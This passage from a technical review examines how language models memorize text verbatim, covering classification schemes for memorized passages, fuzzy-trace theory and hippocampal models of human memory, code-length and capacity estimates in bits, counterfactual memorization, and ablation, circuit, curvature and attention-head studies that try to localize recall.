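| Division of the memorized passages | Lowest F1 score | Score expected by chance |
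|---|---|---|
| Guessed, or the rest | 89.0% | 33% |
| Repeating or counting pattern, or the rest | 87.7% | 33% |
| At least six copies, or the rest | 80.8% | 33% |
| At most 50 copies, computer code, or the rest | 72.8% | 25% |
| Recitation, reconstruction or recollection | 64.7% | 25% |

In the best division, a passage counts as guessed if it fits one of Prashanth and colleagues' templates or if its continuation largely repeats its prefix. A continuation meets the second condition if it scores at least 0.5 on either ROUGE-L or ROUGE-3, which measure the overlap between texts. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps, and ROUGE-3 counts shared runs of three words. Dentan and colleagues call everything else that the model memorized "recall", so this class is also defined by exclusion.

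The rule treats a stock phrase as guessable only if the passage repeats it, even though a model can easily guess "much" after "thank you very". A passage made up of unrepeated stock phrases would therefore count as recalled, even if a control model could complete it.

With the three original classes, the classifiers correctly identified 90% of reconstructed passages and 77% of recited ones, but only 67% of recollected ones. They misclassified 18% of the recollected passages as reconstructed and 9% as recited. Dentan and colleagues conclude that recollection isn't a distinct form of memory, and that memorization from a few copies may be an illusion. They also see no sign that a high number of copies triggers a different mechanism.

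Their results don't support such strong conclusions. Random labels would have been right for only 25% of the recollected passages. The classifiers could also separate passages with at least six copies from other memorized ones far better than chance, but that may be due to the type of text, since heavily copied passages are often licences or boilerplate.

The score of 89.0% has a similar weakness. Repetition in a text creates diagonals in the attention grid whether or not the model has memorized the text. Since Dentan and colleagues define guessing largely by repetition, their classifiers could do well simply by detecting repetitive text. A stricter test would include repetitive passages that the model can't complete.

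To see where the classes differ, they traced each of the classifiers' answers to the parts of the grids that produced it. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the lower layers mattered most for guessed passages, peaking at layer 6. The most important weights there lay on diagonals linking the continuation to matching words in the prefix. For recalled passages, layers 31 to 36 mattered most, especially the weights connecting each token to the few just before it. The middle layers mattered most for passages the model had not memorized.

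Dentan and colleagues interpret the short-range connections as ordinary language ability filling gaps between memorized words, much as Huang and colleagues had proposed. But a chain like Rubin's would also make the model rely on the last few words. The analysis leaves out the MLP layers and, unlike circuit studies, doesn't test whether recall fails without these connections.

Evidence from training suggests that recollection may be distinct after all. Eichin and colleagues compared 32 recited passages, 32 recollected ones and two sets of 32 that the model had not memorized. They excluded code and repetitive text, so few of these passages should be guesses in Dentan and colleagues' sense. They simulated training updates that included the passages, using saved copies of the one-billion-weight Pythia. They measured whether each update's direction would help or harm the model's prediction of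 a passage, on a scale from −1 to 1.

An update from the passage itself scored 0.3 to 0.4 on average for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for the others. Updates from other text tend to undo the memorization of recited passages until further copies restore it. They did this mainly in the lowest layers and had almost no effect on recollected passages.

This doesn't contradict the attention results, because training could preserve two passages differently even if the model produces them in the same way. But both the sample and the differences are small. The recollected passages may also have had near-copies in the training text, which a count of exact copies would miss.

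### Two processes in human memory

Psychologists have also combined storage and reconstruction in theories of human memory. In fuzzy-trace theory, Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna propose that people store two records of an experience in parallel. A verbatim trace holds surface details such as the exact words, and a gist trace holds the meaning. According to *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, people retrieve the two separately and lose access to verbatim traces sooner. Someone who has read the words "pine", "oak" and "willow" can use a verbatim trace to reject "maple" as a word they read, but may accept it if they remember only that the words were names of trees.

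Psychologists often test this with lists of related words. *Representation of shared surface information and false memory* gives the example of a list with "bed", "rest", "awake" and "dream". People who have studied the list often say that it contained "sleep", which it did not.

Brainerd and colleagues later developed a model of recall in which people either access a memory directly or reconstruct it. After reconstructing it, they judge whether the result is right by how familiar it seems. Researchers can estimate how often people use each process from their answers over several tests, as the trial in *Music Therapy Enhances Episodic Memory in Alzheimer’s and Mixed Dementia* did.

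These theories allow one experience to leave both kinds of trace, whereas the classifications of model recall give each passage a single label. *FictionalQA* (2025) comes closer to fuzzy-trace theory. It distinguishes three kinds of memorization, which can occur together: verbatim; factual, where a model gives the content in other words; and stylistic, where it copies the form but not the content. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, reproduced the narrator's name and the hard-boiled style of *Sandman Slim* but not its sentences.

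Fuzzy-trace theory doesn't say in detail how general knowledge and stored details might combine to rebuild a text. Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, describe one possible mechanism for memories of scenes. Their computer model has a network that learns what scenes usually look like and a separate memory that represents the hippocampus, a brain region needed to form new memories. It handles a new scene in four steps:

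1. The network predicts each part of the scene.
2. Where the prediction error exceeds a threshold, the memory stores that part in detail.
3. For everything else, it stores only a short general description.
4. To recall the scene, the network generates a typical version from the description, and the stored details replace the corresponding parts.

Spens and Burgess tested this on simple pictures of coloured shapes with added white squares that the network could not predict. With a higher threshold, the memory stored fewer details, and the recalled pictures were more typical and less accurate.

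To recall a novel word for word, such a system would have to store every prediction error, however small. If the novel has "sofa" where the network predicts "couch", leaving out the correction would preserve the meaning but not the wording.

Spens and Burgess (2026) extended the idea to text in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, using the language model Mistral 7B to supply the general knowledge. For each of 500 short stories, their system stored a list of numbers representing the gist. In some tests, it also stored the one or three phrases that were hardest to predict from the gist. Storing more phrases made recall more accurate but took more space.

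In one story, a girl visits an aquarium. The system stored the surprising detail that she napped on the way, and its recalled version added that her favourite part was the shark tank. In another story, a woman oversleeps on her first day at work. When the system stored only the gist, its recalled version added that she got lost on the way to the office. Like the readers in Bartlett's study, the system filled gaps with things that usually happen.

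Neither study explains verbatim recall by language models. Spens and Burgess aim for approximate recall, and their models first store a new memory outside the network that holds general knowledge. Replaying the stored memories then trains that network, which can eventually reconstruct the events approximately, without using the store. A transformer has no separate store, so training has to put specific passages directly into the same weights as general knowledge. Their work does show that recall can depend on stored details and still reconstruct most of the content.

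### How well the classes hold up

The rule for reconstruction misses many predictable texts because, as Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge, its templates cover only some of the patterns a model can continue. For instance, they class a piece of code as recollected although it defines a function numbered 5 and then an almost identical one numbered 6. They also apply the rule for recitation before the rule for reconstruction, so a counting sequence with six copies in the training data counts as recitation, though the model could produce it without having seen any of them.

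Recollection covers the memorized passages that the other rules leave out, so it includes any whose patterns or near-copies those rules miss. When Huang and colleagues checked apparently rare passages by hand, they found a pattern or near-copy that could explain every one in their sample. Prashanth and colleagues looked for near-copies and found that rare passages with more of them were no more likely to be memorized. But they matched passages by overall meaning and similar prefixes, so the near-copies could continue differently and might teach the model a competing continuation.

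A model can also combine several routes to recall a single passage. One of the recited examples, with seven copies, is a biblical list that runs "from the tribe of Levi 12,000, from the tribe of Issachar 12,000". After a few entries, a model can copy "from the tribe of" and "12,000" from earlier in the list. It can't get "Issachar" that way, so the names and their order must come from training. If the list had five copies, it would be classified as recollection. Dentan and colleagues' rule would probably classify it as a guess because most of its words repeat, even though the model can't guess the names.

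Ordinary prose is mixed too, though less visibly. After 10,000 updates, less than a tenth of the way through training, Eichin and colleagues' one-billion-weight model ranked the right token first for over 80% of the tokens in passages it would later recite. For passages it never learned to recite, the figure was a little over half as high. The model could predict many tokens in a passage without being able to recite it, just as Huang and colleagues' control model predicted some memorized tokens. Whether the model recites the passage depends on the remaining tokens, which a single label for the whole passage doesn't identify.

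## How much of a passage the weights hold

If a model's weights store a passage as a sequence, they should contain much more information specific to it than if the model mostly reconstructs it. Information theory offers a way to measure that information in bits.

### Code length

With a technique called arithmetic coding, a compression program can use a language model's predictions to encode a token with probability p in −log₂ p bits. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, one eighth costs 3 bits, and near-certainty costs almost nothing. The code length of a 50-token passage is the sum

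L = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ p₅₀

The number of bits needed to encode a continuation using the model's predictions is −log₂ P, where P is the probability of the exact continuation, as in probabilistic extraction. The average per token is the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. Xu and colleagues' model had a perplexity of about 16 on excerpts it had trained on once, or about 4 bits per token. For excerpts with 128 copies in the training data, the average was 0.014 bits per token.

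The passage-specific part is the code length under a control model minus the code length under the trained model:

S = L(control) − L(trained)

Suppose a control model needs 3 bits per token for a page of a novel, and a model trained on the novel needs 0.05. A 50-token passage then takes 150 bits with the control and 2.5 bits with the trained model, so training on the novel must have supplied 147.5 bits. For a template, such as the standard footer of a web page, the control might need only 0.1 bits per token and the trained model 0.05. Fifty tokens then take 5 bits and 2.5 bits, so training on the template supplied 2.5 bits. The trained model has about an 18% chance of producing either passage word for word. The control's chance is 1 in 32 for the template and about 1 in 10⁴⁵ for the novel.

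A program without a model would have to treat every token as equally likely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it would need about 15 bits to encode each token, or about 748 bits for 50 tokens. The table breaks down this total.

| Source of the bits | Page of a novel | Template |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 598 (80%) | 743 (99%) |
| Training on the passage | 147.5 (20%) | 2.5 (0.3%) |
| Left to chance | 2.5 (0.3%) | 2.5 (0.3%) |

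Storage and reconstruction are now percentages of one total, but those percentages depend on the starting point. A program that used word frequencies might need only 10 bits per token, which would lower general ability's share of the novel page to 70%. The 147.5 bits would stay the same, so they are the better figure for comparing passages. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports an average of four to five characters per token, so the passage takes up 200 to 250 bytes as plain text, while 147.5 bits is about 18 bytes.

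A bit count doesn't identify the mechanism. The 147.5 bits could be links in a chain of phrases or corrections to a few surprising words, and they could sit in one layer or in all of them. The average also doesn't show how unevenly the bits are spread across the words. Ten unexpected words at 12 bits each and forty easy ones at 0.75 total 150 bits, the same as fifty words at 3 bits each. S is closer to a minimum for what training on the passage must have left in the weights than to a measure of how much room the passage takes up. A model that stored every token separately, without using its own predictions, would use about 748 bits for the page, but the difference in code length would still be 147.5.

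### How many bits fit into a model

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of small models using sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a set of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence 704. General ability doesn't help a model predict random tokens, so any saving in code length must come from memorizing the sequence.

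In one study, models with 100,000 to 20 million weights were trained on sets of different sizes, for a million updates each. The models memorized small sets completely. With larger sets, the total number of memorized bits levelled off. A model with 6.9 million weights reached about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Across all the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision did not go into memorization.

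The figure depends on the training. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same kind of sequences and got 3.95 bits per weight when they trained all the weights of a small model for 256,000 updates, but 3.04 after 16,000. A similar test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave 0.78. Earlier work on invented biographies found about 2 bits per weight after a model had trained on each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit after 100 times.

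Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, doubt that capacity is proportional to the number of weights. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts, with up to 40,000 exposures to each fact, and searched for the best training settings at every size. The number of facts a model could learn perfectly grew exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers in its residual stream. They conclude that large models may hold much more than earlier estimates suggest. But their models also had a table with a row of numbers for every person, place or thing in the facts. This table grew with the number of facts and could hold much of the information. Their largest set had fewer than 50,000 facts.

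These disagreements hardly matter for a whole body of training text, because most of it can't be in the weights word for word, in any form. The version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold about 29 billion bits. If each token of ordinary text needs 3 specific bits, as in the novel example, that is enough for fewer than 10 billion tokens, or 0.06% of the text. Even if the model could use all 16 bits of every weight, it would hold less than 0.3% of the text, with no room left for general knowledge.

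A single book needs very little space, though. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, or roughly 60,000 tokens. At 3 bits per token, its specific content comes to 180,000 bits, which is the capacity of 50,000 weights. Llama 3.1 70B has more than a million times that many weights, so it has ample room for the novels it reproduces and would have had room for *Sandman Slim* too.

Morris and colleagues also studied ordinary web text, where two kinds of information can help a model encode a text in fewer bits. They use *unintended memorization* for information about the particular training text and *generalization* for information about how such text generally works. For example, a training text might ask for 2 to the power of 100 and give the 31-digit answer. A model that can do the multiplication doesn't need to store the digits. To separate memorization from generalization, they compared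 each model with a reference model trained on much more text of the same kind.

As Morris and colleagues enlarged the training set, unintended memorization rose until the text no longer fitted into the weights, then fell as the models began to generalize. With very small sets, they could extract every training sequence by prompting the model with its first 32 tokens. With the largest sets, the models completed training sequences hardly more often than sequences they had never trained on, so nearly all the correct completions came from generalization. The researchers had removed all duplicates from the training data, so this result doesn't extend to text that is repeated many times, such as well-known books or licences.

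A few sequences were exceptions. One model, trained mostly on English, could repeat a whole Japanese sequence from a single token. Of its twenty most memorized sequences, 17 contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. Training on English doesn't help a model predict Japanese characters, so encoding them with a control model takes many bits, and memorizing them saves more bits than memorizing an English sentence.

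### Training with and without the passage

For random strings, simple arithmetic gives the code length under a control. For real text, somebody has to train the control. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined the counterfactual memorization of a document x as

mem(x) = average performance of models trained with x − average performance of models trained without x

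They averaged over many models because two training runs differ by chance even on the same text. For each of three collections, they took about two million documents and trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of them. Each document was in the training text of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models could be used for all the documents. *TRAP* (2026) instead uses a single pair of models, each trained on one half of the data. This gives the right answer on average, but the result from any one pair is noisy.

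Zhang and colleagues scored each document by how much more accurately models predicted it when they had been trained on it, measuring accuracy as the share of tokens for which a model ranked the right one first. A news report in capital letters about discrimination against Jewish job applicants scored 0.65. An automatically written notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because the collection contained near-identical notices about other companies, so models trained without this one predicted it almost as well. The most difficult documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them had not learned them.

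Accuracy is a coarse measure. A control counts as wrong whether it gives the right token a 40% chance but ranks another token first, or gives it one chance in 100,000. Encoding the right token takes 1.3 bits with the first control and nearly 17 with the second. If log₂ probability replaces accuracy in the definition of counterfactual memorization, the result is the difference in code length S.

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) applied the counterfactual test to much larger models. The main one was OLMo-3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. Its developers had saved a copy before a late stage of training that included a collection of Python code, and this copy served as the control. From the collection, the researchers picked 5,000 functions (self-contained pieces of a program) whose logic an author might want to protect.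 They gave both models each function's opening line and the code before it, then compared their output with the original.

The control, which had not yet trained on the collection, reproduced 1.2% of the functions near-verbatim, and the fully trained model reproduced 1.6%. Only 0.5% were counterfactually memorized, so a test without a control would have given a figure more than three times as high. Some of the functions the control reproduced were probably boilerplate that any good programmer would write. Others may have been recalled, because the collection consists of rewritten code and the control may have trained on the originals.

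Two functions can do the same thing in different words, so Meeus and colleagues also tested what the code does. An AI coding agent set up each original function so that it could run, and devised ten different inputs for it. The agent then ran the original and the model's version on each input and compared everything they produced, including return values, error messages and changes to files. A function counted as functionally memorized under three conditions:

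- The trained model's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
- The control's version did not.
- The wording of the trained model's version was not close to the original.

Between 0.3 and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and the programming language. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The trained model wrote differently structured code that gave the same results on 80% of the inputs, while the control's code never matched. The trained model must have learned the values, but it either had not kept the author's wording or did not use it.

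This is what we would expect if the model reconstructed from stored details, though it reconstructed the content and not the text. Python functions that the model reproduced nearly word for word had more near-copies with similar wording in the training text. Those it reproduced only in behaviour had more counterparts that did a similar job in other words, 83 on average. This agrees with Shilov and colleagues' finding that paraphrases add little to verbatim recall. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that the later training may also have made the model a better programmer, in which case part of the functional match is general ability.

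### How memorization builds up and fades

The loss that training reduces is the average code length per token, apart from a constant factor. By following the loss on a passage, researchers can therefore watch its bits enter and leave the weights. Eichin and colleagues split each change in the loss into contributions from the separate parts of an update. Each sequence in the batch makes one contribution, and so does weight decay, a routine step that shrinks all the weights slightly. For every part,

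change in loss = −(sensitivity × size × alignment)

Sensitivity is how much the loss on the passage changes when the weights change. Size is how far this part of the update moves the weights. Alignment is how closely the direction of that movement matches the direction that lowers the passage's loss fastest. Recited passages scored highest on alignment. A movement at right angles to that direction has an alignment of 0 and leaves the passage's loss unchanged, however large the movement is.

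The size of the updates did little to separate memorized passages from others. Updates from recited passages were on average the smallest. Recited passages were also the most sensitive, so updates in the wrong direction caused more forgetting of them. Weight decay also contributed to forgetting, mostly in the lowest layers. Both causes had weaker effects in larger models, which may be one reason those models recite more.

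The loss on memorized passages diverged from the loss on other passages after 256 updates for recited passages and about 1,000 for recollected ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that much memorization happens early in training, but this is hard to believe for the recollected passages. A thousand updates are less than 1% of Pythia's training, so if five copies are spread at random, the chance that the model has trained on any of them by then is below 5%. Most of the early difference must come from near-copies or from passages that are easier to predict. A control model would have shown the same drop in loss, so the bits from this drop don't belong in the passage-specific part.

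The same doubt applies to a prediction test. A simple classifier using measurements taken after 10,000 updates predicted with 91% accuracy which of the 128 passages the model would eventually memorize, compared with 84% from the loss alone. Some of this accuracy may come from recognizing easy text. The problem affects the findings about alignment less, because Eichin and colleagues directly calculated the effect of training on each passage. However, their simulated updates leave out momentum, the part of each update that carries over from earlier ones, because EleutherAI had not saved the necessary data.

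### The choice of control

S is only as good as the control, and "the same model without the passage" can mean several things. For the novel page, S varies with the control even though the trained model stays the same. A control that lacks one copy of the novel but has trained on others might need only 0.1 bits per token, so S would be 2.5 bits. A control that has trained on no copy of the novel but on reviews that quote the page might need 1 bit per token, so S would be 47.5 bits. S is 147.5 bits only if the control has trained on neither copies nor quotations.

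These controls measure different things. The first measures what one more copy added, which is the right comparison for a developer deciding whether to remove a single document. Zhang and colleagues' method makes this comparison, so documents with many duplicates tend to score low. By that standard, a model has hardly memorized the Apache licence. Measuring how much of the licence the weights hold requires a control trained on no copies of it.

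Near-copies make it hard to decide where such a removal should stop. Liu and colleagues' strictest filter prevented nearly all completions, but it also removed nearly a third of the training text. A control trained on the remaining text differs from the original model by much more than a few passages, and it may be worse at English in general, which would make S too large.

Repeated training on the same text can also distort the comparison. It eventually makes a model worse at predicting other text, so the control's code length for the missing passage rises again. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes comparing the trained model with the control as it was when it predicted the passage best. By this stricter standard, memorization begins at the same time or later. Morris and colleagues may also understate memorization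 of web text, because their reference model's larger training set included the passages, so the model could have memorized some of them.

Wei and colleagues come closest to a proper control at scale. They trained control models of up to eight billion weights on up to 500 billion tokens, after removing documents that matched the inserted passages. In an eight-billion-weight model, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss, but exact recall did not increase until there were 16. Bits are therefore more informative than extraction, which missed the information the weights had already gained from fewer copies. Still, 500 billion tokens is only a thirtieth of what Llama 3 trained on, and the method works only for passages chosen before training.

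Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, suggest a test for existing models that doesn't need a second model. They compare the probability of a continuation after its own prefix with its average probability after many unrelated prefixes. If the continuation is likely after all of them, it is probably common text. In the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, 55 to 90% of the sequences that an ordinary extraction test would classify as memorized failed this check. On 50 passages for which they trained controls, their score had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization.

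The check filters out stock phrases but not predictable patterns. "$270" is very likely after a price list that climbs in steps of ten and very unlikely after a random prefix. The list would therefore count as memorized, even though any model that can count could continue it. The check can also miss memorized text if a model tends to produce it after all sorts of prefixes, as might happen with a famous text, because the check would mistake it for a stock phrase.

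Unseen books offer another rough substitute. Cooper and colleagues tested a novel published after Llama was trained, and its most predictable passage had a code length of 53 bits. Their threshold for extraction corresponds to 10 bits. If a passage from *Harry Potter* would be no easier to guess than that one without having seen the book, training must have supplied at least 43 bits for every 50-token continuation the model can reproduce. The true figure is probably much higher for most of these continuations, since nearly all the passages in the unseen novel were harder to predict.

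## Whether recall has its own parts in the network

If a model stores passages separately from its general ability, some components should be used for recall and little else, and removing them should stop the model from reciting a passage without harming its other abilities. If it reconstructs passages, recall should rely mostly on components that also process ordinary text, so removing them should harm both recall and general ability. Counting the bits that a passage leaves in the weights doesn't test this, because the count doesn't show where the bits are or what else uses them.

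Transplanting components into a control model is a less decisive test. A successful transplant would show that the passage-specific part of recall is in one place. But the control model would also supply the general ability that reconstruction needs, so it could recite the passage whether recall is stored or reconstructed.

If removing a component stops the model from reciting every passage it has memorized, that component probably does something required for all recitation, such as recognizing familiar text. Removing a component that holds the words of one passage should disrupt recall of that passage and hardly affect others.

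Most of the evidence comes from ablation. Researchers switch off a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and measure what the model can no longer do. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes ablation as a way to determine whether a component is causally necessary. In a related method, patching, researchers replace a component's output with its output on a different input.

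### Early findings

Researchers first looked for stored knowledge in the MLP layers. Each MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, each with a key and a value. The key determines which pattern in the residual stream activates the neuron, and the value is what the neuron then adds to the stream. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), earlier work argued that these key-value memories contain most of a model's information. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) treats this as one of two main hypotheses, the other being that attention matters more. A neuron whose key matches "were perfectly normal" and whose value favours "thank" would store one step of a memorised passage. But a key can also match a general pattern, such as an open bracket.

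In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues examined the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million weights in 12 layers. They compared paragraphs that the model recites with other paragraphs from its training text. The gradient measures how strongly each weight affects the loss, and for the recited paragraphs, more of it lay in the lower layers. One attention head in the second layer stood out, and it attended mainly to rare tokens.

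Stoehr and colleagues also retrained the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients so that the model would stop reciting. This worked at least as well as retraining all the weights, while retraining a random 0.1% did not work at all. The high-gradient weights clearly matter for recall, but a head that picks out rare words could help the model recognize a passage without storing any of the words that come next.

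Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested the search methods on GPT-2 and Pythia models. They planted new text in a small, known set of weights and checked whether each method could find those weights. In a second test, they switched off the neurons that a method had linked to a text the model already knew. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), which summarizes the results, the methods can find neurons that contribute to recall, but removing these neurons often harms the recall of other sequences too.

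### Circuits that start and continue a passage

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connections that can account for a behaviour. They used the same small GPT-Neo and about 16 million 100-token passages from the Pile's Wikipedia articles. Given the first half of each passage as a prefix, the model recited the second half exactly for 4,047 of them. The researchers then shortened each of these prefixes until the model's output no longer matched the passage. At that point, the next token determines whether the model recites the article or writes something else.

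They built two sets of paired inputs from these shortened prefixes. One set, the decision pairs, tests what makes the model start reciting. Each pair matches a shortened prefix with a similar one from text the model has not memorized. After this second prefix, the model happens to produce the token needed for the recital. For example, after "He competed" in an article about a wrestler, the model prefers "in", although the article continues with "at". After "He officiated" in an article about a football referee, it produces "at".

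The continuation pairs test what keeps the model reciting. Both inputs in a pair share a shortened prefix, but one adds the article's next token and the other adds the token the model predicts. For example, after "a Pakistani", the article has "field", which leads to "hockey", while the model predicts "politician", which leads to "who".

GPT-Neo has about 32,500 connections between its attention heads, MLP layers, input and output. Lasy and colleagues estimated how much the output changes when each connection carries the signal from the other input in the pair. They then found the smallest circuits that reproduced at least 85% of the whole model's effect, which had 141 connections (0.43%) for the decision pairs and 14 (0.04%) for the continuation pairs. Random sets of connections had almost no effect.

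The decision circuit also worked on the continuation pairs. Patching it reduced how often the model chose the memorized token from 97% to 13%, as large a drop as patching the whole model produced. The 14-connection continuation circuit reproduced only 41% of the effect on the decision pairs. Lasy and colleagues conclude that circuits that start a recital can also maintain it, but that those that only maintain it can't start one. Circuit size explains part of the difference, since a continuation circuit with 141 connections reproduced 73% of the effect.

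Patching either circuit could stop recall in other kinds of text. On web pages, it reduced the share of memorized tokens from 91% to about 5%. Restoring recall was harder. When the model had left the passage, patching in the decision circuit restored the memorized token in 47% of cases, and patching in the continuation circuit did so in 24%. This would be expected if many kinds of disturbance can stop recall but only the right signals can start it.

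Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact trigger controls when the model recites, while the text itself is spread through the model. However, their pairs may not isolate recall. Almost any model of English is likely to follow "a Pakistani field" with "hockey", so the 14 connections may do little more than pass on the last word. In the decision pairs, ordinary prediction gives the right token for one of the two inputs, so the circuit found with them could serve sports biographies in general. The circuits also stopped working when Lasy and colleagues patched in zeros or averages instead of signals from the paired input. They had expected this, because such values are unlike any that occurred in training.

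### Sharp and flat directions in the weights

A passage could be stored along its own directions in the weights even if it has no neurons or heads of its own. A direction is a particular way of changing many weights at once, and recall might use some directions while general ability uses others. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by the curvature of the loss.

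Curvature measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from a point where it is lowest. If they move a small distance d along a direction with curvature h, the loss rises by about

½ × h × d²

A small change to the weights does a lot of damage in a sharp direction, where h is large, but makes little difference in a flat one. Earlier studies found that memorized examples have sharp curvature, because a slight change to the weights can destroy an exact answer.

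Merullo and colleagues nevertheless removed flat directions to stop recall, because they averaged the curvature over a large body of text. Suppose a direction used for grammar has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 passages, and a direction used to recite one passage has a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the rest. The averages are 1 and 0.1, so the direction used for reciting looks flat overall even though it is very sharp for one passage.

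Calculating the full curvature of a large model is impractical because it requires a number for every pair of weights. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix, it needs only a record of how the inputs vary together and another of how the gradients at the output vary together. They collected these records for the MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers, from about 20 million tokens. They didn't need to know which of those tokens the model had memorized.

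At layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. Both groups were active on both kinds of text, so their responses differ only in degree.

The researchers then removed the flatter directions from layers 23 to 25, keeping enough of the sharper ones to preserve 60% of the total curvature. Exact recall of 48-token continuations fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit also made the model somewhat worse at ordinary prediction. The loss of ability was uneven:

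| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93 to 99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74 to 86% |
| Arithmetic | 66 to 74% |
| Verbatim recall | 3 to 16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20, 80 and 160, but added them to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on university-level mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions stayed at about 26%. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on some of the most common types of fact.

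So the flat directions support several abilities that depend on precise details, of which verbatim recall is the most fragile. Merullo and colleagues consider two explanations for the arithmetic result. The model may have memorized the sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. If it calculates them, a direction can be flat without holding any memorized text.

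A simpler method gave almost the same result. Singular value decomposition orders directions by how much they contribute to a table of weights, without considering the loss. After Merullo and colleagues removed the smallest contributions from layer 21, exact recall was 3.0%, recall of quotations was 17.5% and perplexity was 22.5. In the smaller OLMo-2 model, the curvature method reduced recall of quotations to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for singular value decomposition. In the larger model, though, it is unclear whether curvature identifies anything about recall beyond recall's sensitivity to removing minor directions.

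### Removing attention heads

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, stopped most recall by turning off attention heads, though they didn't choose the heads for their effect on recall. With the weights frozen, they searched all the heads for ones they could turn off without increasing the loss on Wikipedia articles. They then counted how many known memorized sequences the model could still continue exactly for 32 tokens. For comparison, they turned off the same number of heads at random and averaged the results over five such selections.

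| Model | Heads removed | Recall left | Perplexity before and after | Recall left after random removal | Perplexity after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 8.5% | 10.08, 9.16 | 6.0% | 146.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 14.4% | 7.56, 7.32 | 21.6% | 18.30 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 17.5% | 6.90, 6.73 | 23.8% | 17.20 |

In the Pythia models, the chosen heads mattered more than random ones for recall and much less for predicting Wikipedia articles. This is good evidence that the two are partly separate. But perplexity was measured on the same kind of text that guided the choice of heads, which may be why it improved. Many memorized sequences are code, licences or web-page boilerplate, and a head that doesn't help predict Wikipedia articles may be important for predicting those.

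As a partial check, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the difference in logits between a model's first and second choice of token. In Pythia 2.8B, pruning reduced this difference from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorized text but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on text the model had not memorized, leaving its general confidence mostly intact. A difference of 3.60 still makes the first choice about 37 times as probable as the second, so the pruned model remained unusually confident about many tokens in the memorized sequences.

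Longer prefixes also restored some recall. After pruning, GPT-2 XL still reproduced 6% of its memorized sequences when the prefix and continuation were each 16 tokens long, 9% at 32 tokens and 23% at 50. Some of the sequences differed between lengths, but a 50-token continuation is harder to reproduce exactly than a 16-token one. Much of the text must therefore have remained in the pruned model, which needed a longer prefix to produce it.

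The researchers got a different set of heads when they chose them using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a story passage. Removing those 558 heads from GPT-2 XL left 20% of recall and preserved the model's accuracy on LAMBADA. The researchers infer that memorization is distributed across the attention heads. But two sets of 729 and 558 heads out of 1,200 must share at least 87, and would share about 340 if they were unrelated, so the heads that matter for recall could be among the shared ones. The random control for GPT-2 XL is also doubtful, because the paper reports the same recall counts whether 729 or 558 heads were removed.

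In a smaller model, the one-billion-weight Pythia, Eichin and colleagues disrupted most recall by switching off a single head in the first layer. The model had been able to recite most of the 64 memorized passages in their sample, but it could now recite only 6. The loss on passages it had not memorized rose by about 0.25, a 28% increase in perplexity. A head in the first layer receives only the tokens themselves, before any other layer has processed them, so it is more likely to pass on information about the preceding words than to hold the continuations of dozens of passages. The same search, limited to three attention layers in each model, found no such head in models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

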